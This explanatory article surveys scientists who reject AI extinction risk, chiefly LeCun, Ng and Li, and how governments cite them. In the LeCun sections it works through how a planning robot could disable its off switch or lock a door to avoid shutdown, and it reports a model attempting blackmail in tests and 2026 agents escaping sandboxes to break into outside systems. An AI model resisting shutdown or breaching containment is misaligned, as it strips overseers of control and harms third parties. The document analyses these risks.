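# Eminent AI scientists who reject extinction risk, and how governments have used their standing

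## Who warned that AI could cause extinction, and who disagreed?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI leads to the death of all humans. Governments began to consider it in 2023, after several of the most honoured researchers in the field said publicly that they took it seriously. Others with comparable records called it absurd, remote or a distraction. Governments could therefore find an eminent scientist to support either view, and several appointed scientists from one side or the other to posts, invited them to speak or mentioned them.

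Some of the terms in this dispute sound alike but mean different things. Existential risk includes both extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's future, for instance under a tyranny that nobody could ever remove. Catastrophic risk is the possibility of very large harm, such as mass deaths, whether or not humanity survives. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them. This could lead to catastrophe, but so could a person using an obedient AI system to make a weapon. Present harms are those AI already causes, such as discrimination, disinformation, fraud and the concentration of power. A sceptic, here, is a scientist who publicly rejects or plays down extinction risk, but who may still worry a good deal about other risks from AI.

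### The two statements of 2023

The first statement was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its central demand was that all AI labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, released that same month, was then OpenAI's strongest large language model (an AI system that learns to predict text, the basis of chatbots and of most AI agents). The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn co-founded the institute, which Fortune (2023) counted among the loudest voices for more AI regulation.

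The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the labs did not agree quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts should write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, that would make new systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The institute stressed in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that they did not want to stop AI research in general.

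More than 1,100 technologists and researchers signed the open letter at the start, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The count on the institute's website later reached 31,810, but no lab paused. The best-known scientist to sign was Yoshua Bengio, whose institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

The letter does not contain the word "extinction". The closest it comes is a question about whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might "eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", listed alongside questions about propaganda and lost jobs. So signing it is weak evidence that someone feared extinction. The footnotes also cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues on the harms of large language models. Bender and Gebru later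 attacked talk of extinction as a diversion.

The second statement, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, was explicitly about extinction. In a single sentence of 22 words, the *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories asked for no pause, law or budget, and gave no probability or date. The organisers kept the statement short because they thought experts found it hard to voice their worst fears about AI, and they wanted each expert to see how many others shared those fears.

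The document's strength was its list of signatories. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) described them as the two most cited computer scientists. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI. Other signatories included Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, both in Beijing, and Joseph Sifakis of Grenoble, France, who had won the Turing Award in 2007. The press release also noted that nobody from the leadership of Meta, the owner of Facebook, had signed.

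OpenAI and Google did not comment when the pause letter first appeared. Two months later, their leaders signed a one-sentence statement that committed them to nothing specific. They may have been sincere, but they gave up little by signing. The statement also included neither the signatories' estimates of how likely extinction was nor an explanation of how it would happen.

### Where the scientists' standing comes from

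A scientist's standing is the authority that prizes, discoveries and posts give them with officials and the public. Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun owe much of theirs to the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. They shared it for breakthroughs that "made deep neural networks a critical component of computing", according to the citation in ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019). Deep neural networks are layers of simple computing units that learn from examples, and nearly all current AI rests on them. Journalists soon began calling the three the "godfathers" of AI.

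They disagreed publicly in the spring of 2023. Hinton left Google in May to speak openly about the danger. Later that month, Bengio published an essay on how "rogue" AI might arise. According to jai, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bengio meant an autonomous system that could do catastrophic harm to a large fraction of humanity, which is a broader worry than extinction. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, disagreed with them. He has since left Meta and founded a company, AMI Labs. In October 2026, Forlini (2026) still described him as the only one of the three without deep concern, in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*.

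The jury honoured all three for making neural networks work, not for predicting what such networks would do once they became more capable than people. The award is an equally good reason to listen to Hinton and to LeCun on that subject.

As a young professor, Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet, a database of millions of labelled images that helped set off the deep learning boom in 2012, according to Gioino (2026) in *'Godmother of AI' once said weaponizing AI went against her principles*. Li led AI research at Google Cloud and co-founded Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence in 2019. In November 2026 she became chief scientist of the chipmaker AMD, which had bought her start-up World Labs. Andrew Ng, the third sceptic discussed here, helped start the research group Google Brain and the online-course company Coursera. He writes a widely read weekly letter to AI developers.

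### Four ways to reject extinction risk

People who "reject extinction risk" may hold any of at least four opinions, and holding one does not commit anyone to the others.

The bluntest objection is that AI cannot cause extinction, and LeCun comes closest to making it. At a press event in Paris on 13 June 2023, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He also granted that machines would one day outsmart people, but he believes engineers will keep such machines under control and will not build unsafe ones. That is a forecast about people as much as about computers. His position had hardened a little by 12 October 2026, when he said in Seoul that a superhuman AI that dominates humanity would not arrive suddenly, because AI advances gradually and in many fields at once (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI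 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*).

Ng makes a weaker claim, that extinction is possible in principle but too remote to act on. In a statement to a US Senate forum in December 2023, he estimated the chance at roughly one in 10 million over a century. With eight billion people alive, that is an expected loss of about 800 lives in a hundred years, far too few to rank with pandemics or nuclear war. The argument depends on that estimate, and someone who puts the chance at one in a hundred faces a very different problem. Ng was still dismissive on 17 September 2026, when he described the warnings as "much more science fiction than science", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*.

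In a June 2023 letter, *Existential Risk?*, Ng wrote that he could not see how AI would kill everyone and promised to ask people who thought it might. By October he had their answers, which he reported in The Batch's *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*. Some feared that a malicious person would use AI to make a biological weapon. Others feared that AI would wipe out humans inadvertently, as humans have wiped out other species. Ng found these accounts too vague to assess, but he conceded that nobody could prove that AI would not cause extinction. He therefore belongs with those who think extinction is very unlikely rather than impossible.

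Li's objection is about priorities. In MIT Technology Review's *AI is at an inflection point, Fei-Fei Li says*, from November 2023, she expressed respect for Hinton's concern and thought it worth discussing, but she found other risks "more pressing and urgent", such as misinformation, disruption of work, bias and breaches of privacy. She did not deny that AI could cause extinction. By August 2026 her criticism was sharper. According to a Chinese account by 小小 (2026), *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*, she complained in a Bloomberg interview that extreme talk of extinction was drawing attention away from real policy work. Her objection holds only if attention to one kind of risk has to come at the expense of the other, and the people who warned in 2023 did not think it had to. The pause letter covered propaganda and jobs, and the Center for AI Safety's director, Dan Hendrycks, called on governments to deal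 with misuse and misinformation as well as extinction.

The last opinion is that warnings of extinction serve the companies that issue them. Within a day or so of the May statement, critics were dismissing it as "self-serving hype", according to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. Gebru, a computer scientist known for her work on bias in AI, argued in an October 2026 interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that AI companies were attempting regulatory capture, meaning they wanted to shape the rules in their own favour instead of answering for harm under existing law. Ng, who also considers the danger remote, shares this opinion. In October 2023 he accused large technology companies of spreading fear to avoid competing with open-source AI, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. Much of that competition comes from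 open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run and alter them.

The charge of self-interest is relevant to how far to trust a company's proposals, but not to whether AI could kill everyone, because a company can profit from a true warning. The charge also applies to some signatories much more than others. Hinton, for example, had just quit his job at Google.

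These differences matter when a minister quotes scientists. The state has no reason to spend money on preventing extinction if it is impossible, but some cheap monitoring may be worthwhile if it is merely unlikely, because the estimate could change as AI does. Someone who agrees with Li would move officials and money towards bias and misinformation, but could still believe that the larger danger is real. An official who cites her to show that extinction is a fantasy is therefore attributing LeCun's view to her. Someone who distrusts the companies might want stricter rules for them.

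### The summits

Governments took up the argument at a series of international summits. Britain held the first, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The participating countries, including China and the United States, acknowledged that the most capable AI models could do catastrophic harm. They also commissioned a review of the evidence, chaired by Bengio and now called the International AI Safety Report. Later summits dropped "Safety" from their titles. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024, where leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. France and India co-chaired the third, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025, which gave much more attention to investment, jobs and AI in the public interest. India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

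### How a government can use a scientist's standing

Officials can draw on a scientist's authority in four ways, and each leaves a different trace.

| Use | What officials do | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing | Give the scientist a seat on a commission or an advisory post | A decree or list of members. To show that the scientist's view of risk mattered, papers on why officials chose this person |
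| Giving a platform | Invite the scientist to testify or to speak at an official event | A programme, witness list or published testimony, read together with the names of the other guests |
| Citing | Name the scientist, or the scientist's work, as a reason for a policy | The name in a speech, report or law, attached to a particular claim |
| Adopting words | Repeat the scientist's phrase or argument as the government's own | A distinctive match in wording, with the scientist's use coming first and no common source |

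Appointments are the easiest use of a scientist's standing to document, but also the easiest to read too much into. Li served on the US task force for a National AI Research Resource, according to *AI is a tool, and its values are human values*, a 2024 interview in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, and Quartz described her as an adviser to the Biden administration on AI policy. But she had long argued for public computing power for universities, which was reason enough to put her on such a task force whatever she thought about extinction. LeCun sat on the French AI Commission, fifteen experts whom the government brought together in September 2023 and who reported in March 2024. He too had obvious qualifications besides his scepticism. Governments have also appointed scientists who warn of extinction, and Bengio's chairmanship is the clearest example.

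The Senate gave Ng a platform at its December 2023 forum. Senator Chuck Schumer's office published the written statement in which Ng argued that there was a great deal of hype about the harms of AI. The statement shows that senators had his argument in front of them, but not whether they believed it.

Borrowed wording is the hardest kind of influence to prove. Ng and LeCun both spoke of "science fiction" within a month of each other in autumn 2026, but the phrase is so common that an official who uses it need not have taken it from either man. The official may also have spoken first. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, LeCun blamed careless human design, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, similarly held OpenAI's management responsible. Bessent's remark was in print by 22 September, before the interview with LeCun appeared on 1 October.

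A government may also cite an eminent scientist who rejects extinction risk in response to one who warns of it, so that it can treat the risk as disputed, or as settled in the sceptic's favour. Evidence of this would be an official who answers Hinton or Bengio by pointing to LeCun or Li, or a guest list designed to balance the two sides. Showing that the sceptic changed a decision requires stronger evidence, such as a draft that officials altered after hearing the scientist, or minutes in which they give the scientist's argument as their reason. Without such evidence, it is hard to distinguish a government that a scientist persuaded from one that already wanted AI investment and found a scientist who agreed.

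## Why does Yann LeCun think AI will not escape human control?

LeCun expects machines to surpass people in every kind of intelligence, and he thinks people should welcome this. He has two main reasons for believing that people will stay in control. First, he thinks large language models will never reach human-level intelligence, so engineers will replace them. Second, he thinks engineers can build the replacements to pursue goals that people choose, within limits the machines cannot change. He also argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, that progress will be gradual, and that people with good intentions will have more powerful AI than people with bad ones.

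The first reason matters because LeCun does not consider language models safe. In an interview that The Hub, a Canadian news outlet, recorded before a debate in Toronto in June 2023, he called systems such as ChatGPT "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would still be unsafe if they reached human-level intelligence just by growing larger. He did not expect that to happen, so he was not worried. If he is wrong about that, his opinion of language models puts him much closer to Bengio.

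### What language models lack

According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, LeCun names four missing abilities: understanding the physical world, persistent memory, reasoning and planning. Most of his research concerns the first. He thinks people and animals have a "world model", an internal simulator that predicts what will happen next and what would happen if they acted differently. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he gave the example of a car entering a bend too fast. A learner driver already knows enough physics to expect a skid, while a self-driving system without a world model may need thousands of trials to learn this.

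He supports this with a calculation about data. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun estimated that a large language model trains on about 20 trillion bytes of text, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry 10 bytes a second, the child has received some 1,100 trillion bytes, or about 50 times as much as the model. The estimate counts raw signal, though, much of which repeats from one moment to the next. Children born blind also learn to reason and plan, so general intelligence cannot depend on that volume of visual data.

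The lecture included a mathematical objection as well. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − *e*)^*n*.

If the error rate is 1 percent per token, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time, and a 1,000-token answer is correct about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that such models are "doomed" without a thorough redesign. But the formula assumes that every token has the same, independent chance of being wrong and that no mistake can be undone. Neither assumption holds for a model that detects an error, goes back and tries another route.

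### What the results of 2026 changed

In a 2024 lecture, LeCun listed reasoning, planning and mathematics among the things that language models were not good for. One of his slides illustrated Meta's image generator with a request for a Harvard mathematician proving the Riemann hypothesis "with the help of an intelligent robot". A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, appeared in November 2026.

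In October OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI described the result in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) and published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same month OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on that conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction, as Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026).

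These proofs refute the claim about mathematics, and they are hard to reconcile with the formula, since one uncorrected mistake would invalidate a long proof. LeCun could answer that a model that checks its own work, or has a program check it, is already the redesign he called for. But he would then be conceding that language models can be a working part of the systems he thought they could not lead to.

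LeCun has already made a partial concession. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development, as 박 reported. Software is a large exception for someone who thinks AI will stay under control, because engineers build AI out of software, and an AI agent that breaks into a computer does so by finding faults in the computer's software.

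Several of LeCun's other claims are unaffected, because proving a theorem is no evidence that a machine understands a kitchen, remembers last month or can learn to drive in 20 hours, as he says a 17-year-old can. But language models have improved here too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave general-purpose models ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. That is still well short of LeCun's usual comparison, a ten-year-old who clears the dinner table on the first try.

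The deadlines for LeCun's forecasts have not yet passed. In June 2023 he bet that the current type of language model would disappear within five years, by mid-2028. At a World Economic Forum discussion, while he was still at Meta, he said that current AI was "not very controllable" and that he expected something new within three to five years. In January 2026 he was still warning that the industry was heading towards a "dead end", according to the Courant Institute's *AI Pioneer Yann LeCun Warns the Tech Industry* (2026). The strongest AI systems are still based on large language models.

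The proofs are irrelevant to whether a capable machine would try to escape control or whether engineers could prevent it. LeCun relies on a design of his own to answer those questions.

### How an objective-driven system would work

LeCun calls the design "objective-driven AI". It has six modules. A perception module estimates the present state of the world, and a world model predicts future states. A cost module scores how undesirable each state is, and an actor proposes actions. A short-term memory stores the results, and a configurator sets up the other modules for each task.

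Take a household robot whose task is to fetch coffee. In the 2022 paper, one round of deliberate action has seven steps:

1. The perception module turns camera images into a description of the present state: the robot is in the study, the coffee in the kitchen.
2. The actor proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow from them.
4. The cost module scores each predicted state and adds up the scores.
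5. The actor changes the sequence to lower the total, repeating the previous steps until it has a cheap plan.
6. The robot carries out the first action, or the first few, and the process starts again with fresh images.
7. The memory stores the states and their costs for later training.

Control engineers have used this method, called model-predictive control, since the 1950s. In LeCun's version, the machine learns its world model and part of its cost function, instead of engineers writing both.

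In LeCun's design, the cost of a state is the sum of two terms. The intrinsic cost is hard-wired and contains the system's basic drives, while the "critic" is learned and predicts future intrinsic cost. LeCun insisted that the intrinsic cost be immutable, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". By 2024 he was distinguishing a task objective (get the coffee) from guardrail objectives (do not hurt anyone), which the system cannot alter and which apply to every state it predicts.

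The guardrails also apply at every level of a plan. In the lecture, LeCun gave the example of a trip from his office in New York to Paris. The system's top-level objective is to reduce the distance to Paris, so it sets the airport as a subgoal. The next level's objective is to reduce the distance to the airport, so it plans to go down to the street and find a taxi. The guardrails would rule out a harmless-looking plan to get to the airport if its detailed steps included running someone over.

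This is a serious proposal with an advantage over current practice. Developers make language models behave mainly by fine-tuning them, which means training them further on examples of good conduct. This doesn't guarantee how they will behave in situations unlike the examples. An objective-driven system would check each plan against explicit conditions before acting. LeCun wants systems that are safe "by design", as he put it in a Paris talk that Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribed. In Seoul he cited fine-tuning as a reason not to worry about language models, although he wrote in his 2024 slides that nobody could make them non-toxic and that they were not controllable.

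The main difficulty is writing the guardrails. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a critique from an online forum, argues that the design leads to kind and controllable AI only if somebody solves a hard open problem in the intrinsic cost module. For example, LeCun proposed that a robot's cost should fall when it perceives joy in nearby people. A fixed piece of code would have to recognise joy in whatever internal description of the world the machine had learned. If the code responds to smiles, the lowest-cost plan may be to produce smiles without joy. LeCun's paper offers much less on this problem than on prediction. According to *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, more than half its body is about the world model.

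The 2022 paper leaves two further gaps. First, the intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of fixed terms, but the configurator sets their weights. A guardrail with a weight of zero has no effect, so engineers would also have to fix the weights of the safety terms. Second, because planning is slow, LeCun has the system practise a skill until it can act without consulting the world model or the cost module. He compares this to the fast, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. In that mode the robot imitates plans that once passed the guardrails, but nothing checks the new action before the robot takes it, a weakness similar to the one LeCun finds in fine-tuning.

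Engineers might close both gaps, but nobody can tell yet because the complete system does not exist. LeCun acknowledged this in 2023, when he told The Hub that he had a potential solution, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A minute later he said that he had a solution and so was not worried. According to Fortune (2025), he has also said that world models may take about a decade to mature.

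### Would an intelligent machine resist being switched off?

LeCun believes that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. He told The Hub that humans seek dominance because they evolved as a hierarchical social species, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans are also intelligent but have no such desire, he argues, and the most intelligent people are generally not the ones who want to lead. He thinks a machine will have only the drives that engineers give it, and that they will not give it a desire to dominate. Taylor reported him saying in Paris in June 2023 that if something goes wrong anyway, the machine is still in a data centre "with an off switch".

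The point about evolution is a good reason to reject the film scenario in which a machine comes to resent its makers, but Bengio's argument does not depend on resentment. He told The Hub that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal a system might have, because the system has to survive until it has achieved the goal. Control over its surroundings, including people, is useful for the same reason. Hinton has made similar arguments since he left Google. Stuart Russell illustrates the point with a coffee-fetching robot in *Human Compatible* (2019).

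LeCun's own cost function can illustrate how this works. Suppose the cost is 1 if the robot fails to bring the coffee and 0 if it succeeds, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch the robot off on the way.

If the robot leaves its off switch alone, the expected cost is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Suppose that disabling the switch first costs 0.01 in time and effort and guarantees success. The total cost is then only 0.01, so a planner that minimises cost disables the switch, even though nobody gave it a drive to survive.

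LeCun would add a guardrail, such as a penalty of 0.5 for disabling the switch. That plan's total penalty would then be 0.51, so the robot would leave the switch alone. But if the robot could also lock the kitchen door so that nobody could reach the switch, at a penalty of 0.02, it would do that instead. The guardrail does not cover doors, and 0.02 is less than the 0.1 for leaving the switch alone and the door unlocked. The engineers could add a penalty for locking the door too, and with a coffee robot they may soon run out of cases to cover. With a machine that plans better than they do, they would have to forbid tricks they had not thought of.

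Russell concludes that engineers should not give a machine a fixed objective. Instead, the machine should be uncertain about what people want and treat their behaviour as evidence. If someone reaches for the off switch, the machine then has reason to think that its plan was a mistake and that it should stop. LeCun wants the opposite, an objective that nothing can change. The core of Bengio's proposed system would have no agenda and would only make honest predictions about the world, according to Fortune (2026), and it could also serve as an independent check on more powerful AI agents. Both Bengio and LeCun want to replace today's systems with something safe by design, but they disagree about how dangerous the time before that will be.

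The example shows an incentive but not how strong it would be in a real machine. The incentive may have no effect if a shutdown is very unlikely or the system plans only a few steps ahead. A system may also be unable to act on it.

Anthropic found that its model Claude attempted to blackmail engineers to avoid a shutdown in some test scenarios, Fortune reported. Researchers had set up those scenarios to see what the model would do, so the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use. Reports of such behaviour can also be exaggerated. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, LeCun's partner in the Toronto debate, looked into a widely reported claim that GPT-4 had hired a worker and lied to that person. She told The Hub that a human had guided the model with prompts and typed everything in. LeCun could add that language models mimic behaviour from their training text,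 which contains plenty of blackmail. That would explain Claude's behaviour without a survival drive, but engineers would still have to deal with the blackmail.

### Gradual progress and the jet engine

LeCun often compares AI with the turbojet. He says that asking today how to make human-level AI safe is like asking how to make a jet engine safe in 1930, before anyone had invented one. Engineers later put enormous effort into making jet engines reliable, and people now fly without worrying about them. He expects AI to develop in the same way, through systems as intelligent as a cat and then a dog, rather than through a machine that proves superintelligent when someone first switches it on. He expects engineers to test each system in a sandbox, a computing environment designed to keep a program from reaching anything outside it. If they cannot make the next system safe, he says, they will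 not build it.

LeCun told The Hub that people seriously considered nuclear-powered cars and rockets in the 1950s but abandoned the projects as too dangerous. He takes this as evidence that people stop when a technology proves unsafe.

But the danger of a nuclear car falls largely on its owner and the neighbours, and a country without nuclear cars is at no disadvantage. AI offers its developers a large advantage over rivals, while much of the risk falls on everybody else. It resembles nuclear weapons in that respect, and states built thousands of those knowing the danger. Max Tegmark, who argued on Bengio's side in Toronto, told The Hub that competition could remove human control without any accident. In his account, companies with human managers and armies with human generals lose to those that let AI decide, and each step is gradual and voluntary. Bengio was still describing a race in November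 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

The jet engine comparison is also weak because engineers made jets safe by studying failures, including crashes that killed hundreds of people. If a machine escapes control for good, nobody can apply the lesson to the next model. An engine also behaves on the test stand much as it does in the air, whereas an AI system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. LeCun's analogy fits the many AI failures that people can survive and repair, but not the permanent loss of control that Bengio and Hinton fear most, so he needs some other reason to think that this will not happen.

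Gradual progress would certainly help, since it gives people time to react, but how much time is in dispute. According to LeCun, Hinton used to think that human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away, but by 2023 he had lowered his estimate to perhaps 20. Bengio told The Hub that he did not know when it would come, and that even 20 years would worry him because governments had done so little about climate change over several decades. He had changed his mind because the recent advances needed no new scientific idea, only more computing power and data. Progress of that kind can be gradual and still be too fast for legislators to keep up with.

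### Good AI against bad AI

If engineers can make AI obedient, it will obey criminals too. LeCun answered in the Harvard lecture that "their Evil AI will be taken down by the Good Guys' AI police". He told The Hub that people with good intentions will have more powerful systems because they are far more numerous and better funded. He pointed to social media, where companies already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda and hate speech.

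A social network can survive if content moderation misses a few hateful posts, but an attacker with a biological weapon needs to succeed only once. The defender then has to develop, make and distribute a treatment while people are dying, and more computing power does not remove that delay. Tegmark's example was a mass shooter who asks a superintelligent system to kill as many people as possible. LeCun also insists that AI platforms must be open source, which would give attackers the same good tools as defenders everywhere.

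His answer is most convincing for fraud, spam and disinformation, where both sides act quickly and neither wins permanently. But it assumes that the AI police themselves stay under control, so it is not a separate reason to think that AI will stay under control.

### The Munk Debate

The debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 was one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was that "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Mitchell spoke against it.

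Before the debate, 67 percent of the audience agreed with the motion that AI posed an existential threat, and 33 percent disagreed. Afterward, 64 percent still agreed and 36 percent disagreed. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records this three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the format rewards the side that gains votes.

The second vote is unreliable. Von Wendt (2023) writes in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* that the voting system broke down at the end, so the organisers collected votes by email, and that it is unclear how many people answered. Von Wendt, who openly sided with Bengio, had first seen a final score of 61 to 39, which the organisers later replaced. Munk Debates (2023) also publicised the claim that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions. The figures do not show this, because three points is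 the net change and many more people may have switched sides in both directions.

LeCun and Mitchell agreed on little. In von Wendt's account, Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time, while LeCun thought superhuman AI was coming and people would control it. A listener could therefore vote for their side, which won, and still reject most of LeCun's case. LeCun put the risk of disaster on a par with that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, while Tegmark put it above 10 percent.

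### The escaped agents of 2026

Three years later there were real incidents to discuss: OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, and other companies' models had got into outside systems during tests. Forlini asked LeCun about these incidents in the interview of 1 October. The headline quoted him as having "zero concerns" about human extinction, but in the article he uses those words about the incidents. He said he was not worried "at all" about extinction. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reports the two remarks separately.

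LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable". He said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed" and that many AI labs did not understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher on the other side of the debate had that week named the same weakness in cybersecurity as one of the main reasons AI might do great harm. LeCun also accused people in AI safety of having an agenda and those inside the labs of paranoia, but these accusations do not address their arguments.

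Anthropic had examined its own cases in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In these incidents, which were separate from the Hugging Face attack, Claude models had also broken into real systems during security tests. Some of Anthropic's findings fit LeCun's explanation. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, and a configuration error then connected them to the internet. Anthropic also found no attempt at concealment, so these incidents are poor evidence of a machine plotting its escape.

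Anthropic nevertheless judged the behaviour misaligned. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. A better sandbox would have prevented the damage, but it would not have changed that disposition. The disposition would matter again when people used such models outside a sandbox, which they must do to get useful work from them.

LeCun's explanation of the incidents, which he gave to Forlini, was that "those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do". That is close to what Bengio and Russell worry about, which is a system that carries out its instructions in a way nobody intended. The incidents did limited harm and are weak evidence for or against extinction risk. They are better evidence about whether AI companies will take the care that LeCun expects of engineers. In a 2024 lecture, he said the way to solve the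 alignment problem was "trial and error and testing in sand-boxed systems". Two years later, sandboxes failed to contain systems that he still considered far from human intelligence.

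## Why do Fei-Fei Li and others put present harms first?

LeCun rejects extinction risk because of what he expects machines and engineers to do. Fei-Fei Li makes few such forecasts and argues mostly about what governments should work on first. A reader could agree with much of what she says and still think LeCun is wrong about control.

In a 2023 interview with the Observer, a British newspaper, Li said she was "more concerned about the risks that are here and now". Her institute, Stanford HAI, used the remark as the headline of a notice, *AI Pioneer Fei-Fei Li*, which adds that existential worries are not her priority. So she ranked extinction below other dangers in the same year that LeCun called the idea ridiculous.

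### A tool with human values

Li sees AI as a tool. Tools have no independent values, she told Issues in Science and Technology in 2024, and "their values are human values". She therefore holds the people who build and govern AI responsible for what it does. The harms she describes can happen even if AI never acts against its makers. In her view, AI can support or damage an individual's dignity, job and creativity. It can help a community or worsen bias between communities. For society, it can speed up drug discovery, but also spread disinformation and cause painful changes in the labour market.

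Li's principle is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it does not help much in predicting what AI will do. A tool with no values of its own can still do things nobody wanted, as AI agents did when they broke into outside systems during tests in 2026. The principle makes developers responsible for those break-ins but does not include a way to prevent more of them.

Li does want AI to be regulated. On 14 September 2023, in Li (2023), *Fei-Fei Li's Testimony Before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security*, she urged senators to demystify AI, protect privacy and fairness, make government purchasing transparent and invest in public research. In a television interview two years later, PBS's *Fei-Fei Li* (2025), she compared AI with cars. Early cars killed people, she said, but Americans introduced seat belts and speed limits instead of shutting down Ford or General Motors. She would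 like existing regulators to update their rules in a similar way, with the Food and Drug Administration covering AI in medicine and transport regulators covering self-driving cars. She also said governments should encourage research "upstream" and add guardrails as a product gets closer to consumers and small businesses.

That would work well for a faulty diagnostic program, but it would have done little about the break-ins of 2026. Li's guardrails are strongest where consumers are involved, and the break-ins involved none. They happened while companies and other testers were trying out the models.

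Li's most persistent request is for money and computing power for universities. She told PBS that universities have been "drained of resources", because the chips are elsewhere, academics can rarely get data, and much of the talent goes to industry. She repeated the complaint to Nuwer (2026) in *Fei-Fei Li*. Her remedy is the National AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power, data and training for academics and nonprofits.

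One of Li's reasons is that AI needs independent testing. She told Issues in Science and Technology that most people do not know how ibuprofen works but trust it because public and private bodies have studied it. She wants the public sector to be able to evaluate AI in the same way. A laboratory that can test a model for bias can also test whether it resists shutdown, so people who fear extinction have good reason to support this part of her programme.

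### Has Li changed her mind?

Li has ranked the risks the same way since 2023, but she has become more impatient with people who rank them differently. In November 2023 she still said she respected Hinton's concern. By May 2024 she thought extinction risk was "blown out of control", according to Quartz's *The 'godmother of AI' says stop worrying about an AI apocalypse*. Around the Paris summit, Li had proposed that governments rely on science and not science fiction. When the PBS interviewer asked her, a year after the Quartz article, for an example of getting this wrong, she gave two kinds of hyperbole, the claim that AI will end humanity and the claim that nothing can go wrong with it.

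In her Bloomberg interview of August 2026, she complained that extreme talk was distracting from policy work. She also said that anyone who claims to know better than everybody else what is best for humanity is dangerous, though she named no company or executive. 小小 reported that she accepted some of the blame for public anxiety because she sometimes felt that scientists had communicated poorly.

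Li expressed the same priorities in two interviews released that October, both recorded before AMD announced that it would buy her company. In the Hoover Institution's *Fei-Fei Li On Curiosity, Audacity, And The Quest For Artificial Intelligence*, she told the historian Stephen Kotkin that she worried about deepfakes and about productivity gains that do not lead to shared prosperity, according to Huxiu's Chinese transcript. She was most pained that the technology was leaving teachers behind, from primary schools to universities. In the other interview, which iFeng translated in *AMD李飞飞首次发声* (2026), she objected to the word "replace" and asked people to think of AI as enhancing humans. She added that this was at least what she hoped AI would be.

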